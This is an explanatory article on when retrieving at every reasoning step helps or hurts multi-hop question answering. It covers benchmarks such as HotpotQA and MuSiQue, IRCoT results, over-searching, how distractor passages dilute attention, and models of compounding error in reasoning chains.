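# Why retrieving at every step can hurt multi-step language model reasoning

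## Multi-hop questions and the three ways to retrieve

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches documents and places them in a language model's prompt before or while it answers. Without RAG, a model answers from parametric knowledge, the facts stored in its weights during training, which is incomplete and sometimes wrong or out of date. A RAG system adds a corpus (Wikipedia, a company's files, the web) and a retriever, which scores the corpus's passages against a query and returns the best k. The designer sets k in advance, often to five. BM25, the classic retriever, scores passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Newer retrievers convert the query and passages into vectors and return the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's.

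A retriever returns k passages whether or not any of them is useful. In a search log from *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026), a paper on training teams of search agents, an agent has to name the body of water near Deptford, in London. It searches for "River Thames" with k set to three and gets one passage on the river's course through southern England, one on boat hire at Oxford and Reading, and one on flood relief and a 2010 prize. The agent answers correctly, but two of the three passages didn't help.

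One search is usually enough when one passage contains the answer. A multi-hop question needs facts from two or more documents, and each fact is one hop. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of asking when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born. A reader has to identify Thom Yorke, whom the paper calls the bridge entity, before looking up his birthday. Some multi-hop questions have no bridge entity. "Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?" needs two documents, but both names are in the question, so a single search has a fair chance of finding both documents.

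Models answer multi-hop questions better when they write out their intermediate steps first, a technique called chain-of-thought reasoning. Each sentence of the chain tends to settle one hop, so the end of a sentence is a natural place to search again. A system can search once on the original question (single retrieval), after each sentence or step (retrieval at every step), or only when a rule, an uncertainty signal or a trained policy triggers a search (adaptive retrieval). Searching more often gives the model more evidence, but whether this improves its answers is an empirical question, and most of the results so far come from a handful of benchmarks.

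### The benchmarks and their scores

For HotpotQA, crowd workers wrote 112,779 questions about pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. In one version of the test, the model receives the two gold passages, which contain the needed evidence, shuffled among eight distractors. In the other, it must find the gold passages among the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles.

*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced 2WikiMultiHopQA, a dataset of 192,606 questions made by filling templates with facts from Wikipedia and its structured sister project, Wikidata. Each question comes with its reasoning path, written as subject-relation-object triples, and ten paragraphs, two or four of which are gold, meaning they contain the evidence needed to answer it.

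Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built the *MuSiQue* dataset by joining single-hop questions into about 25,000 questions of two to four hops. One example is "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?", which requires finding that he died in Belfast, that Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and that Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling. Each question comes with 20 paragraphs, and the distractors among them are hard because they are supporting paragraphs for other questions.

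Bamboogle has only 125 questions, all two-hop and written by hand, such as "What rocket was the first spacecraft that ever approached Uranus launched on?" According to *ParallelSearch* (2025), it includes only questions for which an internet search engine did not show the right answer in its featured snippet.

BrowseComp-Plus (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pairs 830 very hard web-research questions with a fixed corpus of 100,195 documents, so that every search agent (a model that writes its own queries and decides when to stop) searches the same documents. Each question has an average of 6.1 evidence documents and about 76 distractors. Each search returns the first 512 tokens (word pieces) of the top five documents.

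These sets differ in how much searching their questions require. Trivedi and colleagues show a HotpotQA question that asks for the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The supplied paragraphs mention only one person known for a satirical novel, so a model can answer without first identifying the author as Kurt Vonnegut. Suppose a model gets each hop right with probability p, and can guess the last hop without the earlier ones with probability r. Reasoning through all k hops then succeeds with probability at most p^k, while the shortcut succeeds with probability r however many hops there are. A benchmark rewards multi-hop reasoning only if r is smaller than p^k. To meet this condition in MuSiQue, Trivedi and colleagues trained models on the later question of each pair with the earlier answer blanked out, and discarded the pair if the models still did well. This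 left only 26.5% of the later questions.

A second problem is that a model may score well on HotpotQA from memory, with no documents at all. Chen and colleagues point out that the dataset draws only on Wikipedia, which models see extensively in training. Testing retrieval on HotpotQA therefore partly tests what the model had already learned.

Two scores measure the quality of the answers. Exact match (EM) is 1 if the answer equals the reference and 0 otherwise. F1 measures word overlap as the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference and the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "Barack Obama" and the model writes "President Barack Obama", those shares are 2/3 and 1, so F1 is 0.8 while EM is 0. Two other scores measure the quality of the search. Recall is the share of the needed evidence that the retriever found,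 and precision is the share of the retrieved passages that were needed. Extra searches can raise recall or leave it unchanged, and they usually lower precision.

### One question, three procedures

The question "Which river flows through the birthplace of the author of *Frankenstein*?" has three hops: Mary Shelley wrote the novel, she was born in London, and the Thames flows through London. Two gold passages would cover all three hops, a biography of Shelley and a passage that places the Thames in London. In this example, every search returns five passages.

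With single retrieval, the query is the question itself. The retriever will probably find passages about the novel and its author, possibly including the biography. It is unlikely to find the passage on the river, because the question doesn't contain the words "London" or "Thames". It might well find an account of how Shelley came to write the book, which may mention her journey along the Rhine in 1814. That account would be a hard distractor because it is on topic and mentions a river, but the wrong one. If the retriever finds the biography but not the Thames passage, recall is one half and precision is one fifth, and the model has to supply the last hop from memory.

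With retrieval at every step, the system searches on the question and again after each sentence the model writes. Here the model writes "*Frankenstein* was written by Mary Shelley", "Mary Shelley was born in London" and "The River Thames flows through London", then gives its answer. That makes four searches and 20 passages, counting repeats. Recall is very likely complete by now, but precision has dropped to 2 in 20, and the last search ran after the model had already written the answer.

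An adaptive system searches only on the hops that its signal flags.

| Procedure | Searches | Passages in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Single retrieval | 1 | 5 |
| Retrieval at every step | 4 | 20 |
| Adaptive, all three hops in memory | 0 | 0 |
| Adaptive, birthplace uncertain | 1 | 5 |

Any current model can answer all three hops from memory, so every search is probably wasted. If the question were about an obscure self-published novel instead of *Frankenstein*, the model would need documents to find the author and birthplace, but it could still name the river from memory if the birthplace were a large city. Whether a search is needed depends on the hop and the model, and a fixed schedule doesn't adjust for either.

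A model can know the fact needed for every hop and still get the answer wrong. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the "compositionality gap" as the share of cases in which a model answers each of two hops correctly on its own but gets the combined question wrong. Press and colleagues had found such a gap in the GPT-3 family, and the 2025 paper confirms it in newer models. In these cases the model has the facts but fails to combine them, and it isn't obvious that retrieving more passages would help.

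The hard part of adaptive retrieval is finding a reliable signal for when to search. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) combines three signals: the model's 0-to-100 rating of its confidence in its current conclusion, a measure of how well the corpus covers the people and things the model has just named, and the agreement among three resampled continuations of an important step. If the signal is poor, the model can skip a search that the answer depended on and that a fixed schedule would have run.

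### IRCoT and the case for searching at every step

The standard implementation of retrieval at every step is IRCoT (interleaved retrieval guided by chain-of-thought), which Trivedi et al. (2022) introduced in *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions*. Their example is the question "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" Lost Gravity is a roller coaster, and the Wikipedia page that the question retrieves doesn't say where it was built. A system must first find out that Mack Rides made it, then look up Mack Rides to learn that the company is German.

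1. Search with the question and collect K paragraphs (K is between two and eight).
2. Show the model the question, all paragraphs collected so far and all reasoning sentences written so far. Let it continue, keep only the next sentence and discard anything after it.
3. Use that sentence, unchanged, as the next query, and add K more paragraphs to the collection, up to a ceiling of 15.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a sentence contains "answer is:" or the chain reaches eight steps.
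5. Give the collected paragraphs to a fresh pass of the model, which answers the question from the start.

The model writes each sentence before it sees the paragraphs that sentence retrieves, so those paragraphs can inform only later sentences and the final reading. When Trivedi and colleagues skipped the final reading and took the answer straight from the chain, GPT-3's F1 on MuSiQue fell from 36.5 to 31.5.

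They tested 500 questions from each of four datasets. Three are described above, and the other, IIRC, has questions about a main passage that the model always sees, with the missing facts on other Wikipedia pages. These are the F1 scores for GPT-3, reasoning in a chain in each case:

| Dataset | No retrieval | Single retrieval | IRCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 47.5 | 53.6 | 60.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 41.2 | 54.8 | 68.0 |
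| MuSiQue | 25.2 | 29.4 | 36.5 |
| IIRC | 52.1 | 49.8 | 49.9 |

On the first three datasets, IRCoT gained 7 to 13 points over single retrieval with GPT-3, and 5 to 15 points with the much smaller Flan-T5-XXL. Recall also rose by 11 to 23 points for GPT-3 across all four datasets. Both methods were limited to 15 paragraphs, so the improvement came from better-chosen text rather than more of it. A 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 using IRCoT even beat GPT-3 using single retrieval, although GPT-3 is 58 times its size.

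Trivedi and colleagues also checked the reasoning by hand on 40 questions from each dataset, counting a chain as faulty if it contained at least one false fact. Compared with single retrieval, IRCoT cut the number of faulty chains by 50% on HotpotQA and by 40% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. These percentages rest on small counts, and the researchers marked the chains themselves, but their examples show that a single search corrects the first hop and tends to leave the later ones to memory. One MuSiQue question asks when the governorship ended in the city where the author of *Sacerdotii Nostri Primordia*, a papal document, died. With no retrieval, GPT-3 named the wrong pope. With one search, it correctly named John XXIII but placed his death in Rome and answered 1870. With IRCoT, it placed his death in Vatican City and gave the correct year, 1952.

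This is a strong case, and in 2022 it was a reasonable ground for searching after every sentence. The exception is the IIRC row, where the extra searches raised GPT-3's recall by 21 points but did not raise its F1. Both kinds of retrieval scored about two points below no retrieval there, a difference within the noise. Trivedi and colleagues think GPT-3 probably already contained the relevant facts. They concede that a separate model call for every sentence takes a lot of computation, and suggest that later systems might decide dynamically when to retrieve. They ran no controlled test against such a system, but others have since. Guo and colleagues, for example, found that their adaptive method beat IRCoT on MuSiQue with about half the searches.

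### What "hurts" is measured against

Retrieval at every step hurts only in comparison with something the system could have done instead, and there are three such alternatives.

The strictest test of a claim that retrieval hurts is a comparison with no retrieval. If a model does worse with searches than without them, the passages have made it miss questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. The IIRC result suggests this kind of harm but does not establish it.

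If retrieving at every step does worse than retrieving once, the later searches did damage, even if the first one helped. IRCoT did better than single retrieval on most of its tests, using models that stored far less knowledge in their parameters than today's models do.

The last alternative to retrieving at every step is to retrieve less often, at better-chosen times. Retrieving at every step can do worse than this and still do much better than not retrieving at all, so a loss shows only that some of the searches weren't worth making. This kind of harm is the easiest to find, and it matters most to people building systems, who can usually choose when to retrieve.

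Besides reducing accuracy, retrieving at every step can slow the answer, raise its cost, or lead the model to reply confidently to a question that has no answer. The 20 passages in the *Frankenstein* example also risk causing context rot, the decline in a model's performance as its prompt grows longer.

Searches of this wasted kind have a name, over-searching: searching when it cannot improve the answer, or after the evidence found is already sufficient. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, make it measurable over a whole set of questions D, some answerable and some not. After a sequence of searches S, a question q scores A(q, S) = 1 if the model answers it correctly, or declines to answer when no answer exists, and 0 otherwise. Overall correctness is the average

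$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{q \in D} A(q,S),$$

and over-searching occurs when further searches add almost nothing to this average while the cost keeps rising. They define it in aggregate because single cases mislead: a model can reach a right answer for wrong reasons, or flip between right and wrong as noisy passages come in.

*SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a method for training search agents to search less, distinguishes two kinds of excess search within a single question. An unnecessary search is one the model makes although its parametric knowledge is already enough. All four searches in the *Frankenstein* example are probably of this kind. A redundant search is one the model makes after it already has the evidence, such as the search on "The River Thames flows through London" by a model that needed documents but had already found a passage on the Thames. The agent can avoid the first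 kind by not searching at all, and the second by stopping once it has the evidence. *Retrieval–Reasoning Processes for Multi-hop Question Answering* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, notes that a model that stops too early misses evidence it needs, while stopping too late lengthens the prompt, adds delay and exposes the model to distractors.

To tell the two forms apart, Tang and colleagues have the model attempt each question several times without search and several times with it. If enough attempts without search succeed, any search on that question counts as unnecessary. If none succeeds but some attempts with search do, the allowance is the fewest searches used in any correct attempt, and searches beyond it count as redundant. The allowance is probably too low for some questions, since one lucky guess after a single search is enough to set it. The labels also change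 as the model trains. In one run, the share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300, so some searches that were necessary early on were unnecessary by the end.

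## Theory: diluted attention and compounding errors

An unnecessary search takes time and can also make the answer worse, even though the model could in principle ignore the extra passages. There are two main theories of why this happens. One is that the extra passages dilute the model's attention to the gold passage. The other is that an unnecessary search sometimes leads the model to replace a correct intermediate answer with a wrong one, which later steps then build on.

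### How distractors dilute attention

A language model uses attention heads to draw information from its prompt. Before the model writes each token, a head gives every token already in the prompt a score z. The softmax function converts each score into a weight, e^z divided by the sum of e^z over all tokens. The weights are positive and sum to one, so increasing the weight on one passage lowers the total weight on the rest of the prompt.

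Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, use this constraint to predict what happens when hard distractors replace harmless ones in a prompt of fixed length. Suppose the gold passage has $T_g$ tokens, each with score z, and the distractors have $T_d$ tokens, a share p of them hard. Tokens in easy distractors, which have nothing to do with the question, score $\Delta_e$ below the gold tokens. Tokens in hard distractors score only $\Delta_h$ below, because their text resembles what the question asks for. The gold passage then adds $T_g e^{z}$ to the softmax sum, the easy distractors add $(1-p)T_d e^{z-\Delta_e}$, and the hard ones add $pT_d e^{z-\Delta_h}$. Dividing everything by the gold passage's contribution gives its weight:

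$$\frac{1}{1+(1-p)a+pb+c}, \qquad a=\frac{T_d}{T_g}e^{-\Delta_e}, \quad b=\frac{T_d}{T_g}e^{-\Delta_h}$$

Here a is the total weight of the distractors relative to the gold passage if they were all easy, b is the same quantity if they were all hard, and c accounts for the question and the instructions.

Since b is larger than a, the denominator grows linearly with p, so its reciprocal falls fastest when p is small. For example, when a = 1, b = 9 and c = 0, the gold passage's weight is 0.50 with no hard distractors, 0.36 when a tenth of the distractors are hard, and 0.10 when all of them are. The first tenth lowers the weight by 0.14, over a third of the total loss. The last tenth lowers it by less than 0.01, because the denominator is already large.

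The derivation gives every token in a category the same score, describes a single head at a single moment, and assumes one gold passage, although a multi-hop question has several. It also doesn't determine how much weight the model needs to answer correctly. In their version, Gao and colleagues leave out $T_g$, reasoning that the gold passage is short. In a long prompt, this omission makes the calculated weight about a hundred times too small, but it barely changes the shape of the curve, which depends mainly on the ratio of b to a.

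In the heads of Llama-3.1-8B that do most to locate evidence, Gao and colleagues found that easy distractors scored 7 to 10 below the gold passage and hard distractors only 2 to 3 below. The average gap between easy and hard distractors was 5.83, which gives a hard distractor token about 340 times the weight of an easy one. For a prompt of 128,000 tokens made of 125-token passages, the formula gives the gold passage a weight of about 0.80 if none of the distractors are hard, 0.10 if a tenth are, and 0.01 if all are.

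### Does accuracy follow the curve?

Gao and colleagues tested the prediction on HotpotQA and on three sets of mostly single-fact questions (Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA). They built prompts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, each with one gold passage among distractors. The hard distractors were Wikipedia passages that BM25 retrieved for the question and GPT-4o-mini judged not to contain the answer. The rest was either random Wikipedia passages or a repeated filler text beginning "The grass is green".

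Their measure is the drop ratio, the share of the total fall in accuracy that happens within the first 10% of hard distractors. If $A_x$ is the accuracy when x% of the distractors are hard, the drop ratio is

$$\frac{A_0-A_{10}}{A_0-A_{100}}.$$

If every hard distractor did equal damage, the first tenth would account for a 0.1 share of the total accuracy loss. For Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, with 128K tokens and filler, Gao and colleagues report a share of 0.58. Their accuracy figures (68.0% with no hard distractors, 45.5% with a tenth, 32.5% with all) give 0.63, and the share is 0.58 only if the range stops at 90% of the distractors. In both cases, the first tenth causes more than half of the loss.

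The pattern is similar on HotpotQA, the only multi-hop set of the four, but it depends heavily on the length of the prompt. These are accuracies with filler as the easy text:

| Model | Prompt | No hard distractors | 10% hard | All hard | Drop ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4K | 86.5 | 77.5 | 67.0 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128K | 70.0 | 47.5 | 48.0 | 1.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4K | 75.5 | 73.0 | 66.5 | 0.28 |
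| Qwen2.5-7B | 128K | 68.5 | 35.0 | 18.5 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 4K | 88.5 | 86.5 | 81.5 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 128K | 90.0 | 76.0 | 69.0 | 0.67 |

At 4K tokens, the first tenth of hard distractors lowers the two Qwen models' scores by 2 or 2.5 points, which is four or five questions out of 200. IRCoT collects at most 15 paragraphs, or roughly 2K tokens at the passage lengths used here, so its chains fall at the end of the table where the losses are small. A search agent on BrowseComp-Plus adds up to 2,560 tokens with every search and would reach 128K after about 50 searches.

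Although attention falls fastest at the start, short prompts may be spared because the loss rises only once attention drops below a threshold. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, found evidence of such a threshold by placing a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in prompts of up to 32K tokens and asking five small open models for the code. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the attention weight on the evidence fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. Across 126,473 trials, the weight on the evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, depending on the model, while prompt length explained 2% to 8%.

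The *Frankenstein* example illustrates the size of the effect. If a hard distractor scores 2.5 below a gold passage of the same length, it gets about 8% of that passage's weight. The gold passage then has a weight of 0.75 among four hard distractors and 0.40 among the 18 distractors that retrieval at every step collects. This drop is large but does not reach Liu's threshold. The comparison is rough because it mixes measurements from different models.

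Liu's results also suggest which distractors matter. Neutral text had almost no effect, even at 32K tokens in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Sentences of the same form about other things, such as the secret code of another noun, also did little harm. Most of the damage came from sentences that gave the river a different code, and a single one multiplied the loss by between 9 and 110. A passage on Mary Shelley's journey along the Rhine is closer to this kind of conflicting answer than a passage on her poetry would be. Liu measured attention without altering it, so the results show that attention predicts failure, but not that it causes failure.

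A rival theory attributes the harm to the strongest distractor instead of the total. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), retrieval fails when any one distractor outscores the evidence, which becomes more likely as the number of distractors N grows. According to Liu, the evidence's margin in one such model has to grow with the square root of log N, so going from 10 distractors to 10,000 only doubles the required margin. *Context Poisoning* treats dilution as a second cause of failure, and in both theories the first few strong distractors do most of the harm.

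The dilution and extreme-value theories differ on whether sharpening the softmax should help. If dilution were the only problem, sharpening should protect the gold passage, since it has the highest score. But when Gao and colleagues lowered the softmax temperature to 0.9 in Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell at every share of hard distractors. They think the change disrupted a model trained at a temperature of 1. In the extreme-value theory, a sharper softmax also gives more attention to any distractor that outscores the evidence.

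### Filtering

Gao and colleagues compared filtering out hard distractors after retrieval with filtering out random passages. In the first run, they started with 131K tokens, 80% of them hard distractors, and removed hard ones until 27K tokens remained, 3% of them hard. In the second, they started with 20% hard distractors and removed only the random passages, ending with 97% hard. The two runs gained about the same accuracy down to 47K tokens. Below that, removing hard distractors helped more. When they shortened prompts while holding the hard share at 20%, 50% or 80%, the three accuracy curves largely overlapped.

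They conclude that filtering helps mostly by shortening the prompt, that removing hard distractors helps only when almost none are left, and that it is better to keep them out of the prompt from the start. For a system that searches at every step, this favors fewer, more precise searches over filtering the results afterwards.

The attention formula explains only part of this. Shortening a prompt while keeping the share of hard distractors fixed shrinks both a and b, so the gold passage's weight should rise, as the results suggest. But in the run that removed random passages, the hard distractors stayed at about 26K tokens, so the removal should have had almost no effect if random passages had as little weight as filler. Random passages probably have much more weight. In a 128K prompt with no hard distractors, Qwen2.5-7B answered 68.0% of Natural Questions correctly when the prompt was padded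 with filler and 44.5% when it was padded with random Wikipedia passages.

### When a search pays for itself

Dilution concerns passages the model has already collected. A system also has to decide, at each step, whether to search at all. *A Theory for Token-Level Harmonization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) splits the effect of retrieved text on each word into a benefit and a detriment, and the same split works for whole steps. Let w be the chance that the model would get the step wrong without searching, f the chance that retrieval fixes a wrong answer, and d the chance that it breaks a right one. Retrieval raises accuracy if

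$$wf > (1-w)d, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad w > \frac{d}{f+d}.$$

Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Verification Hurts*, derived the same rule for deciding whether a model should revise its own draft answer to a financial question. Generic self-checking recovered 8.1% of the facts the drafts had missed and damaged 6.7% of those they had right. Under the rule, such checking helps only when more than 45% of a draft is wrong.

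To see what the rule does to a chain, take some invented numbers. Retrieval fixes a wrong step with chance 0.6 and breaks a right one with chance 0.1, so it pays wherever the model is wrong more than 14% of the time. The question has four steps. Two are known, meaning that the model gets them right with chance 0.9, and two are unknown, with chance 0.4. Searching lowers a known step from 0.90 to 0.87 and raises an unknown one from 0.40 to 0.72. All four steps have to be right, so the chances multiply:

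- no retrieval: 0.9² × 0.4² ≈ 13%
- retrieval at every step: 0.87² × 0.72² ≈ 39%
- retrieval at the unknown steps only: 0.9² × 0.72² ≈ 42%

Retrieving at every step works three times as well as not retrieving here, and it does worse only than better-timed retrieval. That loss grows with the number of known steps. With eight known steps instead of two, the last two figures become 17% and 22%.

The adaptive system also has little room for error. If it skips the search on one of the two unknown steps, its success rate falls from 42% to 23%. Even if it never searches on known steps, it does worse than a system that searches every time once its chance of skipping the search on each unknown step exceeds about 7%. With these numbers, a fixed schedule is a sensible default unless the signal for when to search is very good.

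Measured rates can change the answer. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*, had Qwen3-8B answer about 2,000 TriviaQA questions from memory and again with five retrieved passages. When the passages came from a small pool attached to each question, which usually contained the answer, retrieval fixed about 73% of the wrong answers and broke 7% of the right ones. When they came from an index of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages, it fixed 32% and broke 24%. Putting these rates into the invented four-step question gives:

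| Chance of fixing / breaking | Pays if the chance of error exceeds | No retrieval | Every step | Unknown steps only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 / 0.10 (invented) | 14% | 13% | 39% | 42% |
| 0.73 / 0.07 (passage pools) | 9% | 13% | 55% | 54% |
| 0.32 / 0.24 (Wikipedia index) | 43% | 13% | 12% | 20% |

With the pools, searching everywhere is slightly better than searching selectively, but with the Wikipedia index it is slightly worse than not searching at all. Only the retrieval source differs between the two rows. Dong and colleagues measured whole single-hop questions, not steps in a chain, and applying one average breaking rate to every step is a guess. Passages may well overturn a correct answer more easily when the model is less sure of it.

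The same rates limit what any adaptive system can gain over constant retrieval, because even a perfect gate helps only where retrieval breaks a right answer. This happens on 13.2% of the questions with the Wikipedia index and 3.7% with the pools. *Return or Revise?* (2026) reports a similarly narrow margin for revising drafts with retrieved passages. With one retriever, revision repaired 9.32% of drafts and corrupted 3.05%, so choosing perfectly when to revise would add only about three points over always revising.

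### How a wrong answer becomes the next query

The arithmetic above assumes that one wrong step makes the final answer wrong. In a chain like IRCoT's, where each sentence serves as the next query, a wrong step also changes what the system searches for next. Suppose that in the *Frankenstein* example the model writes that Mary Shelley was born in Bath. The next search returns passages about Bath, including one that says the Avon flows through it, and the model answers "the Avon". The search worked, the passage is true, and the last step follows from it. *THOR* (2026), a framework for multi-hop questions, notes that later hops become increasingly consistent with the wrong starting point, so no single hop reveals the mistake.

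Planning the whole search in advance doesn't avoid the problem. *DeFT-RAG* (2026) points out that a model planning before its first search has to guess the bridge entities, and that it may also write the wrong name into a later sub-question when an answer comes in.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026) call the result search drift in *Beyond Retrieval Failure*. For example, when asked "Who married the publisher of the abolitionist newspaper The North Star?", an agent may fix on William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the paper, and spend its remaining searches on his marriage, even though the publisher was Frederick Douglass. In their test on 1,000 MuSiQue questions, a baseline agent gave 551 wrong answers, and in 382 of those cases it had missed at least one gold passage. Giving the agent a running list of unanswered sub-questions, with the same retriever and corpus, reduced that number to 234, so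 the retriever could probably have found many of the missing passages in the first place. Accuracy rose only from 44.9% to 50.2%, because the agent now more often answered too early or gave up.

Among wrong answers, the share with a missing passage also rose with chain length, from 62% at two hops to 81% at four. Some of that rise would occur without drift, since a longer chain has more passages to miss.

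### Models of compounding error

In the simplest model of a reasoning chain, each of N steps is independently correct with probability p, so the whole chain succeeds with probability p^N. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that when each step is 99% reliable, the chance of overall success falls below 50% at 69 steps.

Even when steps are not independent, the chance that a whole chain is correct is the product of the chances of getting each step right, provided that each chance assumes all earlier steps were right. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to bound the reliability of a chain that checks each intermediate result and retries the ones it rejects. For a four-step chain to be 90% reliable, fewer than 2.6% of the results it accepts may be wrong. More retries don't lower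 that error rate, because they draw on the same candidates and the same check. By analogy, searching again until the model is satisfied with an answer doesn't make the answer more trustworthy unless the new search brings better evidence.

They also sketch a model in which earlier mistakes make later ones more likely, so that the chance of error at step t is q(1 + c)^(t−1). If q is 10% and c is 0.2, the error rate reaches 17% by the fourth step. The chance of getting all four steps right is still 0.9⁴, or 66%, because the extra errors all occur in chains that already contain a mistake. This compounding matters when a system could otherwise have recovered from the earlier mistake.

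*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compares agents' success on short tasks and on tasks about four times as long. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks. The simple model, which assumes independent errors at a constant rate, therefore predicts 33.0% on the long ones, but the agent completed only 22.2%. *Beyond pass@1* attributes the shortfall to correlated errors, but correlation alone would push success above the prediction, because the failures would be concentrated in fewer runs. The later parts of the long tasks must have been harder even for runs that had gone well so far, perhaps because the prompt had grown. The shortfall is also not general. Across all ten models, average success fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, while the simple model predicts a fall to about 34%.

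*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) offers a more optimistic model, in which roughly 5% to 10% of tokens account for most of the risk of error. If every token has a 1% chance of error, an 80-token chain is correct 45% of the time. If only four of those tokens can go wrong, each with the same 1% chance, the chain is correct 96% of the time. In a multi-hop chain, the risky tokens are probably the names of the bridge entities, which would be a reason to search when the model is about to name a new one rather than after every sentence.

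These models leave out self-correction. Wang and colleagues add it with three states: clean, contaminated and failed. At each step, a clean run has a 0.03 chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 0.05 chance of failing permanently. Without recovery, about a tenth of runs survive 100 steps. If contaminated runs also have a 0.25 chance of recovering at each step, about 60% survive. These numbers are illustrative, but the break-even rule misses a possible benefit of retrieval. A search at a step the model already seems to know might turn up a passage that contradicts an earlier mistake, and neither f nor d includes this benefit.

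Agents do not always use such evidence. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample includes only failures, so it leaves out runs that succeeded because an agent caught its mistake.

The product models also treat the searches as separate, although one search may find the evidence for two hops and every passage stays in the prompt for later steps. Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, crudely combine dilution with compounding. They assume that attention on the evidence equals the evidence's share of the prompt's tokens, and they raise that share to the power k for a question with k hops. Stretching a prompt from 256 to 2,048 tokens around the same evidence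 should then cut success on two-hop questions to 1/64 of its starting value. In their test, GPT-4.1's exact match on HotpotQA fell from 57.5% to 30.5%, a serious loss but far smaller than predicted.

A milder version of this effect can be added to the four-step example. Suppose the two known steps come first and each search raises the chance of breaking a right answer at later steps by 0.05. The success rate then falls from 39% to 32% with retrieval at every step, and from 42% to 41% with retrieval at just the unknown steps. The gap grows from 3 points to 9 because the unneeded early searches now make errors more likely at the steps that needed retrieval. An effect of that size is more plausible in the long prompts of search agents than in a short chain. In Dong and colleagues' seven main settings, accuracy with ten passages was never lower than with five.

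## Experiments that add irrelevant text to the prompt

The most direct way to test whether useless passages lower accuracy is to add text to the prompt, keep the question the same, and see how the answers change. Most of these experiments use the same prompt without the added text as a baseline, which represents a system that skipped a useless search. One instead compares against no retrieval at all.

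The results depend on what the added text contains. Irrelevant text is on a different topic from the question. Related but useless text, such as a hard distractor, is on the same topic but lacks the answer. Contradictory text gives a wrong answer. If the question is where Mary Shelley was born, a passage on railway gauges is irrelevant, one on her poetry is related but useless, and one that puts her birth in Bath is contradictory. Researchers have often called all three "irrelevant context", which makes their results seem to conflict more than they do.

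### One extra sentence in an arithmetic problem

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 grade-school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the model must work out Jessica's age. The added sentence compares Jessica's age twenty years ago with that of Claire's father and does not change the answer, which is 24.

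With chain-of-thought prompting, Codex, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family, solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of a sample of 4,000 variants with irrelevant text added. It solved every variant of only six of the 100 problems. The 95.0% is inflated because Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had already solved, so some of the drop would probably have occurred with any rewording.

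This flaw doesn't affect the comparison between kinds of sentence. Codex solved 80.7% of the problems when the added sentence was off topic, such as one giving somebody's shoe size, and 63.1% when it was on topic. Sentences about a relative or neighbor of someone in the problem lowered accuracy more than sentences about strangers. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap every two months, and her neighbor buys shampoo every ten months. Asked for Maria's yearly spending on soap, the model used the neighbor's ten months and answered $960 instead of $48.

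Telling the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised its score from 72.4% to 77.8%, and taking the majority answer from 20 attempts raised it to 88.1%. For 99.7% of the problems, at least one of the 20 attempts was right, so the extra sentence made the model unreliable but rarely made a problem too hard for it.

### Irrelevant passages at every step

Arithmetic problems contain everything needed to solve them. In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) instead tested irrelevant text in a system that retrieves at every step. Meta's Llama-2-13B broke each question into smaller ones, and the system searched on the original question and again after each smaller one. The researchers gave the model either the top Google result, one ranked about ninth, or a random passage that was the top result for another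 question. They compared each condition with the same model using no retrieval.

Adding the top search result to the prompt raised scores on Natural Questions, 2WikiMultiHopQA and Bamboogle. On StrategyQA and Fermi, retrieval at every step did worse than no retrieval, even with a strong search engine. Questions in these two sets don't state the steps needed to answer them, such as "Can Arnold Schwarzenegger deadlift an adult Black rhinoceros?" Adding random passages lowered scores by more than 10 points on average across the five sets.

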